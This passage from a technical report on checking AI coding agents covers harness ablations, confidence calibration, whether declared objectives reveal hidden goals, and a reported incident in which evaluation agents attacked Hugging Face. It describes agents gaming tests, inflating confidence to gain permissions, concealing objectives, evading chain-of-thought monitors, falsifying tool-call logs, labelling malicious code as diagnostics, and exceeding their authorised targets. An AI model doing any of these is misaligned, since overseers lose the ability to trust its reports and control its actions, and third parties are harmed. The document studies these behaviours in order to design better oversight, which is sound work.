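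The last column of the table, which follows from the other figures, shows an inconsistency. Li and colleagues state that every valid run without SpecHarness ended in an accepted completion claim, so the false acceptances should equal the failures. They do for the first three models, but for the other four, a total of 37 failed runs are missing from the false acceptances. According to the appendix, runs could also end at a time or interaction limit. Runs that stopped there without a claim would explain the difference, but Li and colleagues do not offer this explanation, which would contradict their statement that all valid runs ended in a claim.

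The discrepancy does not exaggerate the benefit of SpecHarness. If every failed run had ended in an accepted claim, the mean false acceptance rate without SpecHarness would have been 38.9% instead of 32.8%, and the reduction would have been larger.

A more important limitation of the comparison is that the agents under SpecHarness learned which requirements they had failed and could make repairs, while the agents working alone received no feedback from the validators. All agents had the same limits on tokens and time, but SpecHarness used 1.53 times as many tokens on average and took 1.24 times as long, not counting the preparation of the obligations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore measure the whole system, not the separate effect of taking authority over the record away from the agent.

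### Removing parts of SpecHarness

An ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time, should help separate these effects. Li and colleagues ran one with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both percentages in each row refer to the same 87 tasks.

| Version | Passed | False acceptances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 71.3% | 28.7% | 100.0% |
| Full SpecHarness | 85.1% | 6.9% | 92.0% |
| Without checks before actions | 80.5% | 11.5% | 92.0% |
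| Without validation of effects | 78.2% | 16.1% | 94.3% |
| Without commitment to the ledger | 81.6% | 25.3% | 106.9% |
| Without qualification of validators | 79.3% | 5.7% | 85.0% |

The paper emphasises the version without commitment, in which false acceptances rose the most, from 6.9% to 25.3%. But the results reported for this version are impossible under the paper's own definitions. A false acceptance is a failed run, so no run can count as both a pass and a false acceptance. A pass rate of 81.6% means that 71 of the 87 runs passed, and a false acceptance rate of 25.3% means that 22 were falsely accepted, which adds up to 93 runs. The results reported for AgentSpec on this benchmark have the same fault and add up to 102.3%.

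If the pass rate is correct, there were at most 16 false acceptances (18.4%). Commitment would still make a considerable difference, though a smaller one than the paper reports. The agent would also seem to have gained most of its additional passes without commitment, since 10.3 of the 13.8 points of improvement remained when the researchers removed it. If the rate of false acceptances is correct instead, the pass rate is at most 74.7%, and that conclusion no longer follows. Until the row is corrected, the experiment supports no precise estimate of what commitment contributes.

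The version without validator qualification had the fewest false acceptances, but only because it rejected more good work. It preserved 90.3% of the passes the agent had achieved alone, compared with 96.8% for the full system. A low false acceptance rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a gate is good, because a gate that rejected everything would have no false acceptances.

To test the handling of stale evidence, the researchers made 248 deliberate changes to files and other inputs after validation. SpecHarness marked all 595 affected results as stale and restored 570 of them by running the validators again. Without this mechanism, every change left old evidence in use, as expected from a system that does not track versions. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works for listed dependencies. If nobody had listed the calendar module as a dependency of the date test, the harness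 would not have marked the result as stale after the edit at step 45.

### What remains unverified

Across the seven models, 445 runs passed the official tests, and SpecHarness accepted 78 runs that failed them. It therefore accepted at most 523 runs, so at least about 15% of its acceptances were wrong.

Some errors are unavoidable because the obligations do not cover everything in the official tests. The extracted directions addressed the same general kind of requirement as 573 of the 585 test functions, but closely matched only 406 of them. An agent can therefore satisfy every obligation and still fail a test of a more specific requirement.

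Missing coverage may not explain all the errors. Li and colleagues attribute 35 of the 164 failed runs to requirements outside enforcement and 28 to differences between their validators and the official tests. The other 101 runs fall into categories in which a mandatory obligation should have remained unresolved, for example because the agent reached its interaction limit. SpecHarness should not have accepted those runs. But the first two categories contain only 63 runs, so at least 15 of the 78 false acceptances must come from the other 101. The paper does not explain how the harness accepted them.

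A harness can make the remaining uncertainty visible by returning more than a single "done" to the developer. For the date parser, its final record might be:

```json
{
  "verified": [
    "date-test-passes",
    "public-interface-unchanged",
    "no-tests-deleted"
  ],
  "not_verified": ["cause-of-failure-repaired"]
}
```

The developer then knows to read the edit itself before publishing the repair, and need not spend time confirming that the test still exists.

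## Declared confidence and its calibration

When no validator can test a condition, such as whether an edit fixed the cause of a failure, the agent's own estimate may be the only number the harness has. At step 40, the date-parsing agent declared a confidence of 0.9. Its schema required a number between 0 and 1 but did not specify what the confidence referred to.

### What the number refers to

Suppose the agent has just edited the leap-day code and now wants to run the date test. It could honestly give three different numbers.

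| Statement | Plausible confidence |
|---|---|
| Running the test is an appropriate action | 0.99 |
| The test will pass this time | 0.5 |
| The whole repair will succeed | 0.7 |

A harness that pauses the run below 0.6 would do so only if the agent had the second statement in mind.

Many schemas don't specify exactly what a confidence score means. In a prompt from *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the JSON format describes `confidence_score` only as a "number", and the surrounding text adds that it is a score from 0 to 100 for the model's choice between two outputs. A format in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) more clearly defines the number as the probability that the answer is correct, and requires the model to first analyse what could make the answer wrong.

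Sato's IDP uses the first meaning, confidence that the action is appropriate. This is the hardest of the three to check, because no later event settles whether an action was appropriate. A test result settles the second, and the completion conditions settle the third. A schema can therefore name the event in the field itself:

```json
{
  "p_date_test_passes_now": 0.5,
  "p_task_succeeds": 0.7
}
```

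The harness can't calculate the probability that a whole run succeeds by multiplying the agent's confidence at each step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example in which one toss of a fair coin decides two steps. Each step has a 1/2 chance of success, so multiplication gives 1/4 for the run. But if both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run always fails. Multiplication also ignores repairs, since an agent that breaks a parser at step 12 may fix it at step 13.

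### Calibration and the Brier score

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with the observed rate of success. Of all the steps at which an agent declares 0.9, 90% should succeed. The Brier score measures the error of individual predictions. For *n* predictions, with confidence *c* and an outcome *y* of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is

(1/*n*) × Σ(*c* − *y*)²,

so 0 is perfect and lower scores are better.

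Suppose an agent declares a confidence of 0.9 at each of ten steps and succeeds at six. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. If the agent had declared 0.6 every time, the score would have been (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24.

The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but its declared confidence is useless for deciding which steps to check. A third agent might declare 0.8 at five steps, succeeding at four, and 0.4 at the other five, succeeding at two.

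| Declared confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Calibration error here means expected calibration error, a common measure that sorts predictions into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and success rate across the bands. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A harness can treat a confidence of 0.8 as an 80% chance of success only if calibration is good. To find the steps or runs most likely to fail, it needs a high AUROC.

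### How overconfident agents are

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates of an agent's probability of success made before, during and after its run. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that often involve several files. A second agent built on the same model made the estimates. It could read files but not run tests. Before the run it had only the task and the code. During the run it also had the work so far, and afterwards it had the finished edit. The table shows by how many percentage points the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate.

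| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| A quarter of the way through | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| Halfway | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| Three quarters of the way through | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After the run | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After the run, with instructions to find bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

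GPT and Claude lost confidence almost equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the smaller gaps late in the run do not show that the estimates became better at telling successes from failures. Estimates made after the run were no better at this, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made beforehand reached 0.53 to 0.64, but with 100 tasks these differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking edit raises the reviewer's confidence and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task.

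Guessing each model's average success rate for every task would have produced Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores that Kaddour's team reports are worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. A harness with a record of past runs would have done better to use the average success rate than the agents' stated confidence.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models but roughly doubled the cost. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad edits by about the same amount, so it did not help distinguish them. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates more for bad edits, but the difference was again not significant.

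Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself for its confidence, which is closer to a declaration at every step. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, and estimated their chance of final success after every tool call. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence in the other experiment. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a reviewer whose prompt mentions signs of confusion may be more critical than an agent judging its own work. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident as it worked. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others, so there is little reason to expect greater capability alone to fix overconfidence.

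### When the number becomes informative

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) required five open-weight models to report a confidence score at every step while searching the web to answer difficult research questions. Halfway through the run, average confidence was 77%, but the success rate was 31%. Part of that gap may come from how the score was defined. In the main experiments, it was the chance that the current step would find relevant information, which can easily be high even when the final answer is wrong. Two other versions defined the score as the chance of reaching the correct final answer. Early confidence was also a weak signal in those versions, but the paper does not give separate calibration figures for them.

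The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 at 90%, but it reached 0.85 at the last step. Li and colleagues attribute the late rise mainly to changes of direction. Confidence in a search that the agent later abandons is a poor guide to its final answer. In BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average.

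Agents that worked in a command line changed direction less often, perhaps because their earlier edits and commands limited what they could do next. Three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through such tasks and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. These results are more relevant to the date-parsing agent. They are also much better than the reviewers' results in the SWE-bench Pro experiment, possibly because agents in a command line can run their code. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) similarly found that agents with a code interpreter were less overconfident, while agents with web search were more overconfident.

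Even an informative confidence score may add little to the information the harness already has. Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also found that averaging over all steps can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a run, so developers should measure calibration separately at several points.

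### Agreement between repeated runs

A harness can run the same task several times and count how often the answers agree, instead of asking the agent for a confidence number. Li and colleagues tested this on two models, with eight runs per task. The table shows AUROCs at the end of the run, and the last column gives the best AUROC among ten measures of agreement or uncertainty across the eight answers.

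| Model and benchmark | Stated confidence, one run | Best measure from eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, BrowseComp | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, BrowseComp in Chinese | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp in Chinese | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Stated confidence did better on web research but worse on expert exam questions, at an eighth of the cost. It also generally beat measures based on the probabilities of the model's output tokens.

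*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared similar methods on grading student answers, a single-step task. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error in all six conditions, with an average of 0.14 for the larger models. Voting gives a coarser measure of confidence because five votes can only produce six levels of agreement.

Repeating a task to check for agreement is also harder when the agent changes things. Eight repairs of the date parser need eight separate copies of the library, and an agent can't reasonably send an email eight times to find out whether it should be sent. Agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake either, since all eight repairs could contain code that special-cases the failing test without fixing the parser.

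### The IDP's miscalibration warning

Sato uses the agent's record to detect unreliable values of `confidence_level`. The harness must log a warning when high confidence (0.80 or more) and refusals occur together too often in a window of at least ten declarations. The default threshold for this warning is 0.40. Refusals include any case in which the harness suspends the run for a human decision.

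The draft defines the ratio in three incompatible ways. The rule divides the number of high-confidence declarations by the number of refusals. The explanation beneath it uses the share of high-confidence declarations that ended in refusal. The log entry divides all refusals, including those at low confidence, by the number of high-confidence declarations. Three windows of ten declarations show how far the results differ.

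| Window | Rule | Explanation | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine high, one of them refused; one low, permitted | 9/1 = 9, warning | 1/9 = 11%, no warning | 1/9 = 0.11, no warning |
| Two high, both permitted; eight low, four refused | 2/4 = 0.5, warning | 0/2 = 0%, no warning | 4/2 = 2, warning |
| Three high, all refused; seven low, all refused | 3/10 = 0.3, no warning | 3/3 = 100%, warning | 10/3 = 3.3, warning |

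Under the rule as written, an agent gets a warning when it is confident and usually right, but gets none in the third window, where every confident request failed. If there are no refusals, the rule divides by zero. An implementer should follow the explanation instead, because only that version measures what the warning is meant to detect.

That version is still lenient. If an agent declares 0.9 confidence ten times and is permitted six times, its refusal rate is exactly 40%, which does not exceed the threshold. Sato also describes underconfidence as a problem, because an agent could use it to force constant human review, but defines no warning for it.

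A deeper difficulty is that the harness refuses a request because a rule forbids it, whereas calibration depends on what happens when the action runs. Suppose the date-parsing agent declares 0.95 for every edit and every edit breaks the parser. The rules permit all the edits, so no warning appears. The opposite error can occur when an agent considers an action appropriate but asks for a human decision by setting the urgency field to `REQUIRED`. This always causes a suspension, which the warning counts against the agent even if the person then approves the action.

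To measure calibration properly, the harness would have to store each declared confidence value with a later result, such as the outcome of the next test run. For an estimate covering the whole task, that result would come from the verified completion conditions, not from the agent's claim that it has finished.

### Incentives to inflate

In the calibration experiments, stating higher confidence did not give the agent more permissions. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions largely followed their stated estimates. In one experiment, a model could accept or decline coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. The overconfidence in that experiment therefore looks like honest error.

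The IDP also gives an agent a motive to overstate its confidence, because an organisation's rules can permit an action at one level of confidence and refuse it at a lower one. Suppose the date-parsing agent declares 0.6, receives a refusal that names the required 0.75, as in the draft's example, and tries again with 0.78. Its explanation of the retry is specific enough to avoid a warning if it refers to a field listed in the refusal. The agent could write that it reconsidered the edit and now meets the required confidence, and the harness has no way to check whether it really did reconsider.

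The miscalibration warning would not detect this either, however often the agent does it, because a declared confidence of 0.78 is below the 0.80 threshold for high confidence.

In the draft's security section, Sato offers several defences against inflated confidence. The miscalibration warning should reveal agents that habitually declare confidence of 0.90 or more and are then refused. Rules can give less weight to declared confidence while a warning is active. A separate trust score tracks the agent over time and falls when the agent's declared confidence does not match its outcomes. An implementation must not grant elevated privileges on declared confidence alone, and its rules should also take into account the trust score, earlier refusals and active warnings.

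The last defence is the strongest because it would work even if nobody detected the inflation. The warning is fundamentally weak here because it counts only refusals, while successful inflation produces permissions. The harness's own count of earlier refusals is more useful. A rule could send any retry to a person if the declared confidence has risen but no file, test result or other evidence has changed.

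A harness can reward high stated confidence by accident. Li and colleagues tested a method in which an agent with a confidence below 0.8 had to reflect and replan until its confidence rose above 0.8 or it ran out of steps. The agent can end this loop by stating a higher number, whether or not its work has improved. They got higher accuracy with a similar number of steps by letting the agent finish and restarting the task if its final confidence was below 0.9.

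### Thresholds fitted to past outcomes

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence can help rank cases but is not a probability until someone recalibrates it. A developer can recalibrate it with a record of finished tasks, for example 200 repairs, each with a verified result and a confidence declared at the last step.

| Final confidence | Repairs | Successful |
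|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| 0.90 to 0.94 | 50 | 42 (84%) |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Below 0.80 | 40 | 12 (30%) |

If the team wants at least 90% of automatically accepted repairs to be correct, it can set the threshold at 0.90. This accepts 110 repairs, of which 99 succeeded, and sends the other 90 to a person. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) evaluates confidence scores by the share of answers that a system can automate at a target accuracy. An agent's confidence scores are useless by that standard if they are always 0.9, because every threshold accepts either all of its work or none.

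With only 110 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, so a cautious team would start with a threshold of 0.95. It would also keep checking a random sample of accepted repairs, because checking only the repairs it sent to a person would not show whether confident ones had begun to fail. The team should hide the threshold from the agent. The threshold applies to one model, one prompt and one definition of the field, so a change to any of them requires a new record.

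Recalibrating confidence estimates cannot add information about which tasks will succeed. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted GPT's estimates to the actual outcomes, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the ranking stayed the same, with an AUROC of 0.58. The corrected estimates would therefore mostly lie close to the average success rate of 35%.

### Low confidence as a reason to ask

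In the web research experiments, 95% of the runs that ended with a confidence below 0.8 had failed, so low final confidence was a good reason to call a person. But these runs made up only 46% of all failures, which made high final confidence a poor reason not to call one. Halfway through the run, the same threshold was almost useless, because 68% of the runs it flagged failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

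An agent also has less to gain by understating its confidence than by overstating it. If it understates its confidence, a person has to answer an unnecessary question, which takes time but does not allow a forbidden action. A harness can therefore act on low declared confidence without first proving that the figure is calibrated, as long as it limits how many questions one agent can ask.

The person needs to know what the agent is unsure about. Lin and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in the request, which calls for clarification, from missing knowledge, which the agent can often look up. If the date-parsing agent declares a confidence of 0.5 because it has not rerun the test, the harness should have it run the test. But the agent may instead declare 0.5 because the task does not specify whether 29 February 1900 is a valid date (it is in the Julian calendar but not in the Gregorian). No test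 can settle that, so the harness should ask the developer.

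## Whether a declaration reveals the agent's real objective

Suppose at step 44 the date-parsing agent declares the full objective from step 1, with both limits, and then edits the parser. The declaration is faithful if that objective drives the edit. But agents in four different situations could produce the same record.

| The agent is | What happens at step 44 | Comparison that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
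| Right about its objective | It repairs the leap-day calculation | None, because nothing diverges |
| Mistaken about it | It believes it is repairing the parser, but its edit only recognises the failing test's input | Declaration with action |
| Redirected by text it has read | A comment in the code tells it to change a public function, and it treats this as part of the repair | Action with specification |
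| Concealing it | It knows that its edit only recognises the test's input, and declares a repair because the harness will accept one | Declaration with action |

Comparing the declaration with the specification exposes none of these agents, because the two texts match. The comparison works only when an agent openly states a different objective. The agent at step 40 may have done that. It could have accurately reported its objective, "make the test suite pass", even though that objective was the wrong one. A redirected agent may also declare its new objective.

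A mistaken agent and a concealing agent can make the same edit under the same declaration, so a developer cannot distinguish them by comparing the two. The developer still needs to know which agent it is, because the fix depends on the answer. Sending the specification again may correct a mistaken agent, but it gives a concealing agent better wording for its next declaration. If the agent was redirected, the developer has to find and remove the text that misled it, which is why systems such as IntentGuard trace instructions to their source.

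### What a model's reasoning reveals

One way to look for concealment is to read the model's chain of thought, the text many models write while working on a problem, before they answer or call a tool. Researchers test whether this text is faithful by adding a cue to the prompt that influences the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) summarises two results from this period. Turpin and colleagues found that training models to mention such cues could also lead them to mention reward hacking (earning a reward in an unintended way). When Meinke and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 about harmful actions it had just taken, such as disabling oversight, it mostly denied them. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

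An OpenAI study from March 2026 was more encouraging. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave 13 models simple instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase, and that the models failed badly. A model that can't keep a single word out of its reasoning will probably struggle to keep an objective out as well.

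Six months later, this argument no longer held for OpenAI's newest model. Forkast puts the controllability of the reasoning at 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

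OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. But the system card, the technical document published with the model, reports a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. The card defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the decline appeared at most output lengths.

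Forkast links the less legible reasoning to Astra's architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it does more of its computation without writing text. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried mainly that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, and did not claim that it necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

OpenAI's system card, however, reports no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the monitor behind those flags reads the chain of thought, part of that improvement could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

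The chain of thought gives a harness a weaker check on the declaration than it once did, because a model that can control both texts can make them agree.

### Fine-tuning models to admit hidden objectives

Li and her colleagues tried to make models more honest about their objectives. They wrote two short conversations for each of 385 school-level questions, one starting with a correct answer and the other with a false one. In both, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, which taught it to make occasional mistakes and then admit them. None of the conversations mentioned agents or objectives.

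They then ran the model on four tasks of 20 to 150 turns. In each, the system prompt gave the agent a second objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one, the agent had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. Afterward, they questioned the agent about its objectives.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | After fine-tuning |
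|---|---|---|
| Detection of hidden objectives (F1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective recovered | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |
| Obeys the system prompt when the user contradicts it | 72% | 61% |

The F1 score combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. A perfect score is 1. In a harder version, the agent also had an innocent-sounding second objective to offer if questioned. Adding this objective made no difference to the details recovered on three of the four tasks.

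The rate of false admissions was between 0 and 1%. At 1%, if only 10 of 10,000 runs had a hidden objective, about 10 of every 11 admissions would be false.

The training changed what the model reported but did not significantly change how often the agent completed its hidden objectives or evaded a separate monitor. The drop in obedience to the system prompt is a real problem for an output contract, because developers often put the task's limits there. To avoid this drop, Li and colleagues also left the working agent unchanged and had a fine-tuned copy answer questions about the agent's transcript. This still did much better than no fine-tuning, but innocent-sounding cover stories now reduced what the researchers recovered.

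Further experiments showed what kind of honesty the model had learned. When the researchers trained it only to admit mistakes placed in the conversation, and not to make such mistakes itself, detection fell sharply on two tasks and no details emerged on any task. They then used very hard questions on which the model consistently believed a wrong answer. Training it to judge its answers correctly, against its own belief, removed most of the benefit, while training it to report its mistaken belief restored much of it.

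The method teaches a model to report what it believes, so it helps with concealment but not with sincere mistakes. In all four tasks, the agent could read its hidden objective in its prompt. A model may be unable to put into words an objective it acquired in training, and Li and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to such cases. The pressure to hide the objective was also fairly weak, since it came only from an instruction.

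### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) introduced a proof-of-concept method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. The model does the task, then writes a second output, the confession, which eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes as a structured self-assessment.

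*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a confession to an anonymous tip line, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. The model earns the confession's reward only for honesty, and it keeps whatever reward it got for the task, even if it cheated.

A simple calculation shows why this could work. Let *r* be the reward for the task, and let a confession that the grader considers honest earn 1 point. Suppose the model has cheated, the grader always accepts a true confession, and it detects a false denial with probability *d*. Then the expected totals are

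confess: *r* + 1

deny: *r* + (1 − *d*).

Confessing is better by *d*, however large *r* is. But if the grader can rarely detect the violation, *d* is close to 0 and the model has almost no incentive to confess. So the incentive is weakest for the violations a developer most needs to hear about. Honesty learned on detectable violations might extend to hard-to-detect ones, as it did from school questions to hidden objectives in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

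Barak and colleagues hypothesize that this training will produce maximally honest confessions, and they call their comparison with chain-of-thought monitoring preliminary. A confession also comes after the work, so it cannot stop a tool call. A harness could request one with the completion claim. For the date parser, the agent would list both limits and state whether it had broken each one. The harness would still test both limits itself, as SpecHarness does with its obligations.

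### A short field and free reasoning

A contract requires the agent to state its objective in a short field, and this statement could be more or less faithful than free reasoning. The main argument for the field is that an agent may never mention its objective in a chain of thought, but it cannot skip the field because an empty one fails validation.

Li and colleagues found some support for this when they questioned their fine-tuned model. Interviews worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. The model denied or refused more often when the interviewers skipped the multiple-choice question and made the second question more open. Li and colleagues also observed, anecdotally, that multiple-choice questions with full statements as options worked better than free-form questions.

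Questions about harm also drew fewer admissions than questions about hidden objectives, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful. A field for declaring whether an action departs from the instructions is therefore likely to be more useful than one for declaring whether the action is harmful.

Forcing a model to declare its objective can also produce a convenient answer. In another test, the researchers forced Claude Sonnet 4's reply to begin as an admission, much as constrained decoding forces the start of a field. The model then revealed every detail of its hidden objective. But when it also had an innocent-sounding objective it could offer, it mentioned that objective in 97% to 100% of trials and revealed 40% to 48% fewer details of the hidden one on three of the four tasks.

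A short field is also easy to falsify. An agent can write one acceptable sentence without using the field to plan, but a difficult task may force it to work through its real plan in the chain of thought. This explanation fits OpenAI's suggestion that Astra's evasion may be limited to tasks with little reasoning.

No published experiment appears to directly compare how well chains of thought and declared objectives reveal an agent's real objective. The closest is the IntentGuard experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which agents under attack had to provide a list of instructions but left out many that they carried out. A direct test would give some agents a hidden objective and record each agent's chain of thought, free-text objective and choice from a fixed list in the same run. Separate judges would each see one of these records and try to identify the agent's objective. Some runs would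 have to omit the compulsory fields, because filling them in could change the agent's reasoning.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking an internal test of their hacking ability. Most ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Some tasks are impossible because that weakness cannot be used.

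The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI's technical report links the behaviour to the hardest tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another.

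METR scanned 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether the agents considered their work cheating. Agents often wrote that what they or other agents were doing was unintended. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task, but these concerns only rarely changed what the agents did. The findings contradict an early account by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

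Suppose a contract had required each agent to declare an objective. Several truthful answers were available.

| Possible declaration | Is it true? | Does it agree with the task? |
|---|---|---|
| "Solve the assigned ExploitGym task" | Broadly | Yes |
| "Get a passing score on the assigned task" | Yes | No, it omits the required weakness |
| "Find out how the scorer works" | Yes, for most agents | No, the task does not call for this |

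The first declaration would match the specification even though the agent was attacking another company. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents acted to solve the evaluation tasks, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be right, because the agents kept the final goal but abandoned the restriction on how to reach it, just as the date-parsing agent would if it deleted the failing test.

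The third declaration would have been the most revealing. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and the classifiers found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, the program that graded their work. METR did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, a contract should ask for the purpose of each action as well as the goal of the task, because these agents' purposes departed from their instructions.

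Redirection by other agents and mistaken beliefs also contributed. Of the same 100 agents, 25 had taken an assignment from another agent or joined a division of labour, and they may have treated the other agents' messages as instructions. The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so a truthful declaration could have repeated that error.

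It is uncertain whether the agents would have declared their purposes truthfully. According to OpenAI, they were "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the scorer. Their short descriptions for outsiders were less candid. One agent labelled a malicious code change as temporary diagnostics, and another described a malicious file as a test. Like these labels, a declaration is short and has a reader who can object.

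The labels also made the investigation harder. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading. Sol's account of the supposed diagnostics did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. A judge model that reads an agent's declaration before assessing the action could make the same mistake, so the harness should also have the judge assess the action without the declaration.

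Comparing the action with the specification would not have depended on the agents' honesty. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI applied a review system it already offers to customers, in which a second model examines tool calls before they run if they need elevated permissions. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. But because these runs came from an attack, the tests don't measure how often such a system would interrupt ordinary work.

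A compulsory urgency field that lets the agent call for a person might have achieved little. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting anyone, and none did. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and the field would have helped only the others, who saw no way to report.

The incident also shows why the harness should store declarations where the agent cannot change them. METR estimates that agents falsified records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different attempts.

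### Declarations as a training signal

A developer with thousands of recorded runs may want to use the declarations to train the next model, for example by rewarding agents whose stated objectives pass the check. This can teach the model to state acceptable objectives whether or not its behaviour improves, so that the check flags fewer problems and is also less able to detect them.

The developer should therefore keep the verdicts on declarations out of the reward and use them only to find runs that need attention. Choosing the model or prompt that triggers the fewest objections applies a milder form of the same pressure.

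The Hugging Face incident offers some support for leaving agents' stated reasons out of training. Agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem interested in altering their chains of thought. METR suggests that they may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, though METR is not certain. OpenAI later searched the reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating and probing of forbidden systems had increased as training went on. That search would have been much less useful if OpenAI had trained the reasoning to look acceptable.

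Rewarding results instead of declarations also has risks. In one of those training runs, an agent that had to recreate a software library copied the hidden original instead and received a positive reward. The completion conditions have to exclude such shortcuts before they can serve as a reward.

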